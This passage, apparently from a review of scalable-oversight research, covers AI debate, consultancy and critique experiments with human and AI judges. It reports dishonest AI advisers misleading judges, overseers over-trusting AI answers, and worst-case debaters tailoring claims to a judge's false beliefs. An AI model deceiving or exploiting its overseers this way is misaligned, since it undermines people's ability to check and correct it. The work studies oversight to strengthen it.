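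With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would be roughly zero to 21 percentage points, but they were not fully independent because some shared a story or a question. Consultancies also began four months later than debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the gap disappeared, with Michael and colleagues reporting 78% accuracy in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies.

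The consultancy average combines very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, which implies that honest ones convinced the judge about 88% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of those where it argued for the correct one, perhaps because a judge who has not caught a lie may still suspect one.

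Michael and colleagues then reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong, about two dozen of each kind, and often found several causes in one session.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
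| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing her mind | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Better debaters or a rule against stopping early could prevent many of the errors in debates. The most common error in consultancy should get worse as advisers get better at hiding evidence. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in an answer were right only 88% of the time.

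A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters did help human judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. In the test phase, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). With only 47 questions in the test, though, a different selection might have given a noticeably different gap between debate and consultancy.

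If anything, these judges were underconfident. Excluding debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%, halving the error rate. When Khan and colleagues read the failed debates, they most often found that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In failed consultancies, the judge had usually failed to get the key quotations from a dishonest adviser.

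### Why the results changed

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | No debate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, human writers (2022) | 90 seconds | 73%, with quotations | – | 72% |
| Two turns, human writers (2022) | Up to 5 minutes | 75%, with quotations | – | 72% |
| Human debaters (2023) | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters (2023) | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
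| GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The later experiments changed several things at once. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why theirs succeeded: judges could not skim the story and ignore the debaters, they could ask questions, and a debate could always go on for another round. The ability to ask questions looks like a weak explanation, since Khan and colleagues found that judges' questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

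Longer debates probably help in some cases. A judge who stops after the opening statements has heard no reply to a lie, and a quarter of the failed human debates ended at that point. A debater who expects a reply also has less to gain from lying. But the counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment did not help, and the AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested did best after one or two rounds. A human experiment that hid the story from the judge and varied only the number of rounds would settle the matter, but nobody ran one.

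The evidence that quotations matter is stronger. They accounted for the whole improvement in the single-turn experiment. When Khan and colleagues removed them from debates before an AI judge, the judge's accuracy fell, because a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. The same AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Weak use of evidence may also explain why GPT-4 did not help in 2023, since it quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 team "basically got the models to be good enough at debating".

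The later studies also compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a person who already has the relevant quotations and some time with the story. Michael and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who might be lying, and Khan and colleagues added a comparison with judges who had only the question. Neither later team gave human judges the quotations from both sides without the arguments. Much of the gain from debate may therefore come from having two opponents search the text for evidence, and little from what they say about it.

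### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI more than debate does because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. But in the experiments the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. With a real system that is right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%, better than the judges in either of the debate experiments.

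Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should instead let the adviser choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, even a scheming adviser will learn to tell it. Roger gives an example in which this works better than debate. Arguments for the true answer score 52 on average for persuasiveness and arguments for the false answer score 48, with unpredictable random swings of about 30 points. A judge who compares one argument from each side picks the true answer only about 54% of the time, but an adviser who wants the highest expected score always argues for the truth.

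A researcher from the debate experiments defended the even split in a reply to Roger. If the adviser starts out 90% accurate, a judge can reach 90% without supervising anything, so it is hard to tell how much information the method adds. The researcher thought it would be fair to compare open consultancy with a debate in which the AI system also chooses its answer. Khan disputed the premise that truth is more convincing when only one side speaks. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw just one might accept either.

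The human data partly support both views. In the 2023 consultancies, honest advisers convinced judges 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, as Roger's argument requires. But when Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one, at least with an AI judge, so the advantage of honest advisers could shrink as advisers become more persuasive.

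The same figures show how much the even split matters. If an adviser is right on a fraction a of questions, and judges respond to honest and dishonest advisers as they did in 2023, their accuracy is

0.88a + 0.60(1 − a)

This gives an accuracy of 74% when a is one half. It exceeds the 84% that judges reached in debates once the adviser is right more than about 86% of the time. Even then, judges would accept 40% of the adviser's wrong answers, compared with 16% in debate. Debate can therefore be safer even when it is less accurate on average. The true gap may be wider, because people will probably question an adviser less if they know it is usually right.

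*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found this trade-off with AI judges. When a single AI adviser chose which answer to argue for, a setup called consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On questions about an article the judges could not read, where the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy.

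Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested how much rebuttal adds to hearing both sides. They showed a simulated judge two one-sided cases together, written by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. This "double consultancy" closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of debate's advantage in that experiment came from hearing both sides, and a smaller part from rebuttal. None of these studies repeated the comparison with human judges and a story the judges could not read.

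### When the judge lacks skill instead of a document

The people who judged debates about hidden stories could have answered nearly all the questions if they had read the text. They understood the quotations, knew the quotations were genuine, and needed only to see the right ones. The physics judges had all the information in the question about the ice cube, but they could not tell which argument about it was sound.

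If an engineer is judging a debate about AI research and one debater says that transcript 3,118 is missing from the results, she can look it up, much as the judges could rely on a certified quotation. But if the debaters disagree about whether dropping long transcripts biases an honesty test, she can't settle the question by finding a line in the file. Obfuscated arguments are a danger in disputes of this kind. Michael and colleagues did not find them a significant problem in their own debates, but the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a few short passages were usually enough. They warn that a debater may not be able to convey knowledge built up from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition, by showing a few passages.

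Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. When only the debaters could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When the judges could see everything the debaters could, and the debaters' only advantage was ability, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did better alone.

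These judges were AI models from 2024 that had not been trained to judge debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that their training had prepared them more for answering questions. People may do better, as they did on the QuALITY questions, where human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and the best AI judge reached 76%. But the results give no reason to expect that accuracy on stories the judge cannot read will carry over to problems the judge does not understand.

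Judges also had no existing opinions about the plots of the hidden science-fiction stories to influence their decisions. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In 2025 and 2026, researchers first tested AI debates with no hidden text on human judges who already had beliefs about the question.

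## Judges who start with a wrong belief

An engineer who judges a claim about an honesty test usually has opinions about it before the debate begins. If she thinks length limits do no harm, the debater who argues for that view starts with an advantage. The debate can correct her only if she recognises the better argument when it supports an answer she believes is wrong.

### How belief colours an argument

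People find it hard to judge an argument separately from whether they agree with its conclusion. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann (2026), psychologists at University College London, asked Americans how far they agreed with political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate short arguments for those claims. Some arguments gave relevant evidence, while others were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that participants rated the good arguments higher, but that agreement with the conclusion affected ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did. One of the three experiments included pairs of arguments that used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning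 participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

In a follow-up with 112 people, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), belief in an argument's conclusion still affected ratings more than the argument's consistency did, though by a smaller ratio than in the earlier study. On a six-point scale, consistent arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones, while arguments whose conclusions people most strongly believed scored 1.2 points higher than those whose conclusions they most strongly disbelieved. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

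Relying on prior belief is sometimes reasonable. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out that someone whose belief rests on many good sources has reason to doubt a single argument against it. Suppose the engineer gives the true answer a 20% chance, and the debate then produces evidence that is three times as likely if that answer is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. Because this is still below 50%, she gives the wrong verdict even though she reasoned correctly.

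The experiments on argument quality suggest that her belief may also make the honest debater's evidence look weaker than it is. If the evidence looks half as strong, her odds reach only 1.5:4, or 27%. Her belief then counts twice, in her starting odds and in how she reads the evidence. Engineers with the same training may well share the belief, which would make the error systematic.

### Debates about COVID-19

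In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues selected judges by their beliefs from 650 Americans who answered a survey. They chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, for example that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness. Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, and then answered again. GPT-4o filled every AI role and could cite sources. The researchers supplied misinformation as well as reliable material so that the dishonest side had sources to cite.

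| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points overall, and by about the same amount in both groups. The paper's abstract gives 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the differences between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. The mainstream figure is large mainly because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy. The sceptics' figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

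Sceptics also began only two points behind, so a judge's general outlook only weakly predicted whether they were wrong on a given claim. Many of the claims, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women, have no obvious connection to views on vaccines or masks. The judges' first answers better show how debate affects someone who is mistaken. The published percentages imply that judges started with the wrong answer in 165 of the 448 debates and switched to the right one in 74 of them, or 45%. They started with the right answer in the other 283 and switched away from it in 43, or 15%.

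Judges who began with a wrong answer were less likely to change it when they were more confident. After a debate, 62% of those with low confidence changed their answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

Consultancy did not improve average accuracy because its effect depended on whether the consultant was honest. When an honest consultant disagreed with a mistaken judge, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time, a much higher correction rate than in debate. But when a dishonest consultant disagreed with a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Over all 448 sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. GPT-4o fooled judges in 63% of sessions as a dishonest consultant, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants in the hidden-story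 experiments.

One weakness of the comparison between debate and consultancy is that the debate judges were a selected group. After the consultancy sessions, Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 judges for their thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasoning. These 51 probably knew no more about COVID-19, since their first answers were only slightly better, but they had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. The 6.9-point gain compares these judges with themselves, so it does not depend on the consultancy results, but it was measured only in hand-picked judges.

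The judges' probabilities were also of limited use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse.

### Debates about little-known technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper for 2026. Its ten topics include quantum computers, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. People are more likely to have a vague impression of these topics than a firm conviction about them, whereas most people had heard a great deal about COVID-19 before they were asked to judge a debate on it.

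Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speed. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. In this example, the choice was either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and then decided that supersonic travel was not viable. About half the participants in each experiment held the false general belief. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody gained practice.

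Among the 92 people in the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among its 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had read about, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, and these judges may have done no better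 than guessing.

### How big the gain really is

The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. False statements that sound more plausible than the true ones can cause this, and the researchers wrote the false statements to be convincing. But people in the other four experiments answered questions from the same set and started between 50% and 52%, so the debate group's low start was probably partly bad luck. Someone who guesses wrong and then guesses again will be right half the time, so an unlucky group tends to improve even if it learns nothing. This may explain some of the 16-point gain.

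Two of the paper's other experiments provide a good check on this. In both, people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Up to that point their task was the same as in the basic experiment, so the results can be combined.

| What judges did after reading the debate | Judges | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
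| Discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The combined gain is 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than the headline result. Groups doing the same thing gained 16, 11 and 4 points, which shows how far off an estimate from about 100 people can be.

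Estimates for judges with a particular belief are even less certain, because they rest on 45 to 77 people in each experiment. None of the changes within these groups was significant after correction. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of judges with the false general belief rose from 28% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Of all judges who began with the wrong specific answer, 35% changed to the right one, compared with 45% in the COVID-19 debates.

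Flaws in the answer key may explain some of the remaining errors. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources and wrote the false ones themselves, without having experts in each field check them. In the supersonic example, the statement they count as false is partly true, since the US government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress withdrew the money in 1971. A well-informed judge could be marked wrong on such a question.

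### Confident verdicts, votes and discussion

A developer might try to get more accurate verdicts from judges like these by acting only on the ones they are sure of. Carro and colleagues tested this with people from the basic experiment and the human discussion groups. Accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts and 75.0% over those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. This filter discards 72% of the verdicts, leaving about 60. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, where judges had no earlier beliefs to be confident about, a similar filter raised accuracy to 94%.

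Voting gave the highest accuracy of any method. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact, rather than convening panels, and counted their answers as votes. With a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted in proportion to the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Weighted voting was right in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority.

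Most of this gain comes from the debates themselves. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Voting also left the effect of prior belief intact. With weighted votes, groups in which most members held the true general belief reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most held the false one.

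Discussion did not make judges more accurate in one experiment, where two to four people talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Six of the 127 judges switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. Among people who talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and confidence also rose. A developer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would therefore do better to record it before the judges talk.

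### AI judges with beliefs

The debate safety case uses a simulated judge for nearly all its verdicts, so it matters whether AI judges handle wrong beliefs as people do. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge debates in character. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. People scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. It is unclear why a persona should help. The model has the same knowledge from training with or without a persona, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference.

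Higher accuracy did not make the persona judges good copies of people. They gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement this close to the rate expected by chance is little evidence that a simulated judge reproduces human verdicts.

Carro and colleagues tested newer models both as they were and with a false general belief written into their instructions.

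| AI judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no belief added | Accuracy before and after debate, false belief added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Without an added belief, these models mostly answered correctly before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after it. With a false belief, two became less accurate after the debate, and none came close to the 44% that people with false beliefs reached. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so some may have kept the false belief because they were following instructions rather than because they failed to identify the better argument.

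Small models were swayed by the order of the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, with no belief added, was right in 67.7% of debates when the true side's argument came first and in 27.3% when it came second. Judge ability also mattered in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), which found that debate beats consultancy for AI judges only above a certain level of ability.

In panels set up by Carro and colleagues, AI judges that held a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a developer who kept only the confident verdicts would keep more of the mistakes. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When the researchers required panels of three copies of the same model to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

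### What 58% accuracy can support

If people choose the right answer 58% of the time after a debate, training could in principle make use of their verdicts. In the training model of Rad and colleagues, the result depends on J, which is accuracy minus error rate for a judge who picks between two answers. At 58.6% accuracy, J is 0.17, so training would slowly favour the truth. Judges with the false general belief were 44% accurate, which gives a J of −0.12. On questions where nearly everyone shares such a belief, training would favour the false answer, even though debate had made every group of judges more accurate.

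The safety case also needs a low error rate, and 41% is far too high. Even 1% could be too high for the AI research agent if the errors were correlated, and repeating the debate does not help when the judge starts each one with the same belief.

Nobody proposes that an AI company use judges from the general public who have read only 600 words on an unfamiliar subject. Expert judges with more time should do better, and the COVID-19 judges, who had practice and could question the debaters, reached 70%. But experts tend to hold their beliefs with more confidence, and confident judges in the COVID-19 debates were the least likely to give up a wrong answer.

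Both experiments also measured reliability on questions the researchers chose. Carro and colleagues wrote the two statements in advance, assigned one to each debater and did not tell the debaters what the judge believed. Nobody had trained the debaters to win over these judges. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore describe average, not worst-case, reliability.

Suppose instead that an AI system made only claims the judge was already wrong about. At the rate of correction in these experiments, she would end up right 35% of the time, assuming the arguments were no more persuasive than those Claude Opus 4.5 wrote without any training for the task. To measure the worst case, researchers would have to let the debaters tailor their choice of claims to the judge and score her only on those claims.

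## Judges helped by AI critiques and explanations

Judges in the debates about COVID-19 and little-known technology already held wrong beliefs when they began. An AI assistant can also give a judge new ones. Critique assistance, which OpenAI has tried on ChatGPT training data, is simpler to set up than debate because it needs no opponent or rounds of argument. But without an opponent, no second AI system objects if the assistant is wrong or leaves something out.

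### From critique to verdict

A developer trains or instructs an AI model to read a question and an answer and to criticise the answer, usually quoting the passage that contains each flaw. Software may score these criticisms and drop the weakest. The judge reads the answer, checks the remaining criticisms, adds any flaws she has found herself and rates the answer. Her rating then helps to train the model that wrote the answer, or determines whether anyone uses the answer. Like debate, the method assumes that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one.

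Critique assistance can mislead a judge in two ways. She may accept an invented flaw or a mistaken verdict from the assistant without checking it, or she may stop looking for flaws once she has the assistant's list. Suppose she finds 50% of serious flaws on her own, and the assistant independently finds 60%. If she searches as hard as before, together they find 80%. If she only checks the list, they find 60%. That is still more than she found alone, but she now catches none of the flaws the assistant misses, whereas she used to catch half of them.

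In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) says researchers should split the cases by whether the assistant was right, rather than rely only on such averages. Judges trust the assistant too much if its help makes them do worse on cases where it was wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes on cases where it was right.

A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. If the engineer rejects the honesty-test script because of a badly named variable, an experiment that scores only verdicts will count her as right. But the developer could rename the variable and resubmit the script with the real fault intact. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most scalable oversight research has scored only the verdict. They provide sets of flawed solutions in which experts have identified the actual error.

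### Early successes

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. Some also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms, which they could adopt with a click. These people found flaws in more of the AI-written summaries and rated them lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

The hardest test used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a planted flaw. Judges found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI help. The summary writers considered 73% of criticisms valid when judges worked alone and 71% when they had help. Judges with help made many more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

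Judges with help reported about 50% more flaws across all the summaries than unaided judges did. But they took about as many from the AI's list as unaided judges found in total, so they found about half as many themselves. They may have stopped looking, or the list may have included flaws they would have found anyway.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a chatbot before answering questions from two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY asks about a story, which participants had five minutes to look at. On both tests, people with the chatbot scored higher than people alone or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific facts.

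OpenAI then tested critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review, which provided a ground truth for scoring critiques. They trained a model called CriticGPT on human ratings of critiques, and it caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

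Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could vary CriticGPT's output from about two comments per answer to about five by changing how strongly they rewarded length. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data. The experiments with faulty automatic checkers suggest favouring longer lists, since wrongly accepting bad answers did more damage there than wrongly rejecting good ones. But longer lists take more time to check, and judges may stop checking them properly.

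Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They also reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much critiques help a reader, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The researchers also had no ground truth for these answers, so some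 contractors may have accepted problems that were not real.

### What people knew and the chatbot did not

Recchia and colleagues searched the transcripts of the 2022 chatbot experiment for signs that questioning the chatbot had helped. On MMLU, people sent more messages when they got the answer wrong (5.6 on average) than when they got it right (4.5; p = 0.013), and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern reappeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY.

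They suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. That alone can produce an impressive result. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her a score of 47.5%. A chatbot gets 65% of the questions right, regardless of whether she knows the answer. If she defers to it whenever she doesn't know, she scores

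30% + 0.7 × 65% = 75.5%

She beats the chatbot by more than ten points without finding a flaw in any of its output. If the chatbot improves to 95%, her advantage falls to 1.5 points, and it disappears once the chatbot has all the information she has. An AI company that relied on this kind of oversight would lose it as its systems became more capable.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably have longer conversations about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. It also doesn't explain the gains on QuALITY, since nobody could already know the plot of an unfamiliar story.

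### Questioning a chatbot without prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions most people would know little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They made an initial guess, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. People's initial guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, they were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's direct answers (p = 0.003). A second group first read arguments the chatbot had written for both answers. They scored 73%, not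 significantly different from 75%.

Across both groups, the published figures imply that people rejected about 100 of the chatbot's 576 right answers and corrected 72 of its 192 wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind these corrections. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, the person caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. A more capable system that lied consistently would give judges fewer contradictions to find.

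Reading arguments for both answers did help when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits the earlier finding that an opponent protects a judge mainly when the adviser is wrong.

### Judges who saw the AI's answer first

The main experiment gave judges more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For each question, the judges:

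1. stated how likely they thought each answer was
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"
3. revised their probabilities
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI chatbots
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half the judges also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 might suggest looking up the exact meaning of a particular word. Another ten people, who were not part of the main experiment, researched its questions without seeing any AI output.

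| Who answered | Accuracy | Standard deviation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| Judges who saw its answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Judges who saw its answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Ten people without AI | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions made no significant difference overall (p = 0.19). In the first of two waves, judges who had them did slightly worse than judges without them (p = 0.027). This difference disappeared in the second wave, when judges earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

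Of the ten people without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 judges in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish an average, but their wider spread of scores suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer moved both strong and weak judges closer to GPT-4's own score.

After 20 minutes of checking, the average judge was more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on the questions where oversight mattered because the answer was wrong. Bonuses for accuracy did not prevent this. Judges did respond to the truth to some extent, since their odds moved about twice as far towards GPT-4 when it was right as when it was wrong.

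Judges' notes suggest how they went wrong. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One judge wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another understood little of the legal material and accepted GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 was usually right.

Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if the answer were wrong. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident in the AI. If 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise her confidence to 94%. If it would expose one only 20% of the time, finding nothing should raise it only to 79%. A judge who doesn't know the field can easily mistake the second kind of search for the first.

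Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment cannot fully separate confirmation bias from a lack of skill, because judges who searched with open minds might also have failed to find the decisive fact. Researchers could separate the two by having a large group investigate the same questions before seeing the AI's answer, but the ten people who worked without AI in this experiment were too few for that.

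Hiding the AI's answer until the judge has done her research might help, but it is not always possible. If a developer asks judges whether a model is telling the truth when it claims to be safe, the judges already know the claim. They may also expect it to be true because the model is usually right about other things.

### When help beats both the person and the AI

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both only where people alone were more accurate than the AI. A team at Google DeepMind looked for such cases within a task that AI did better overall.

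Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed as the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. They therefore used people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest.

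| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

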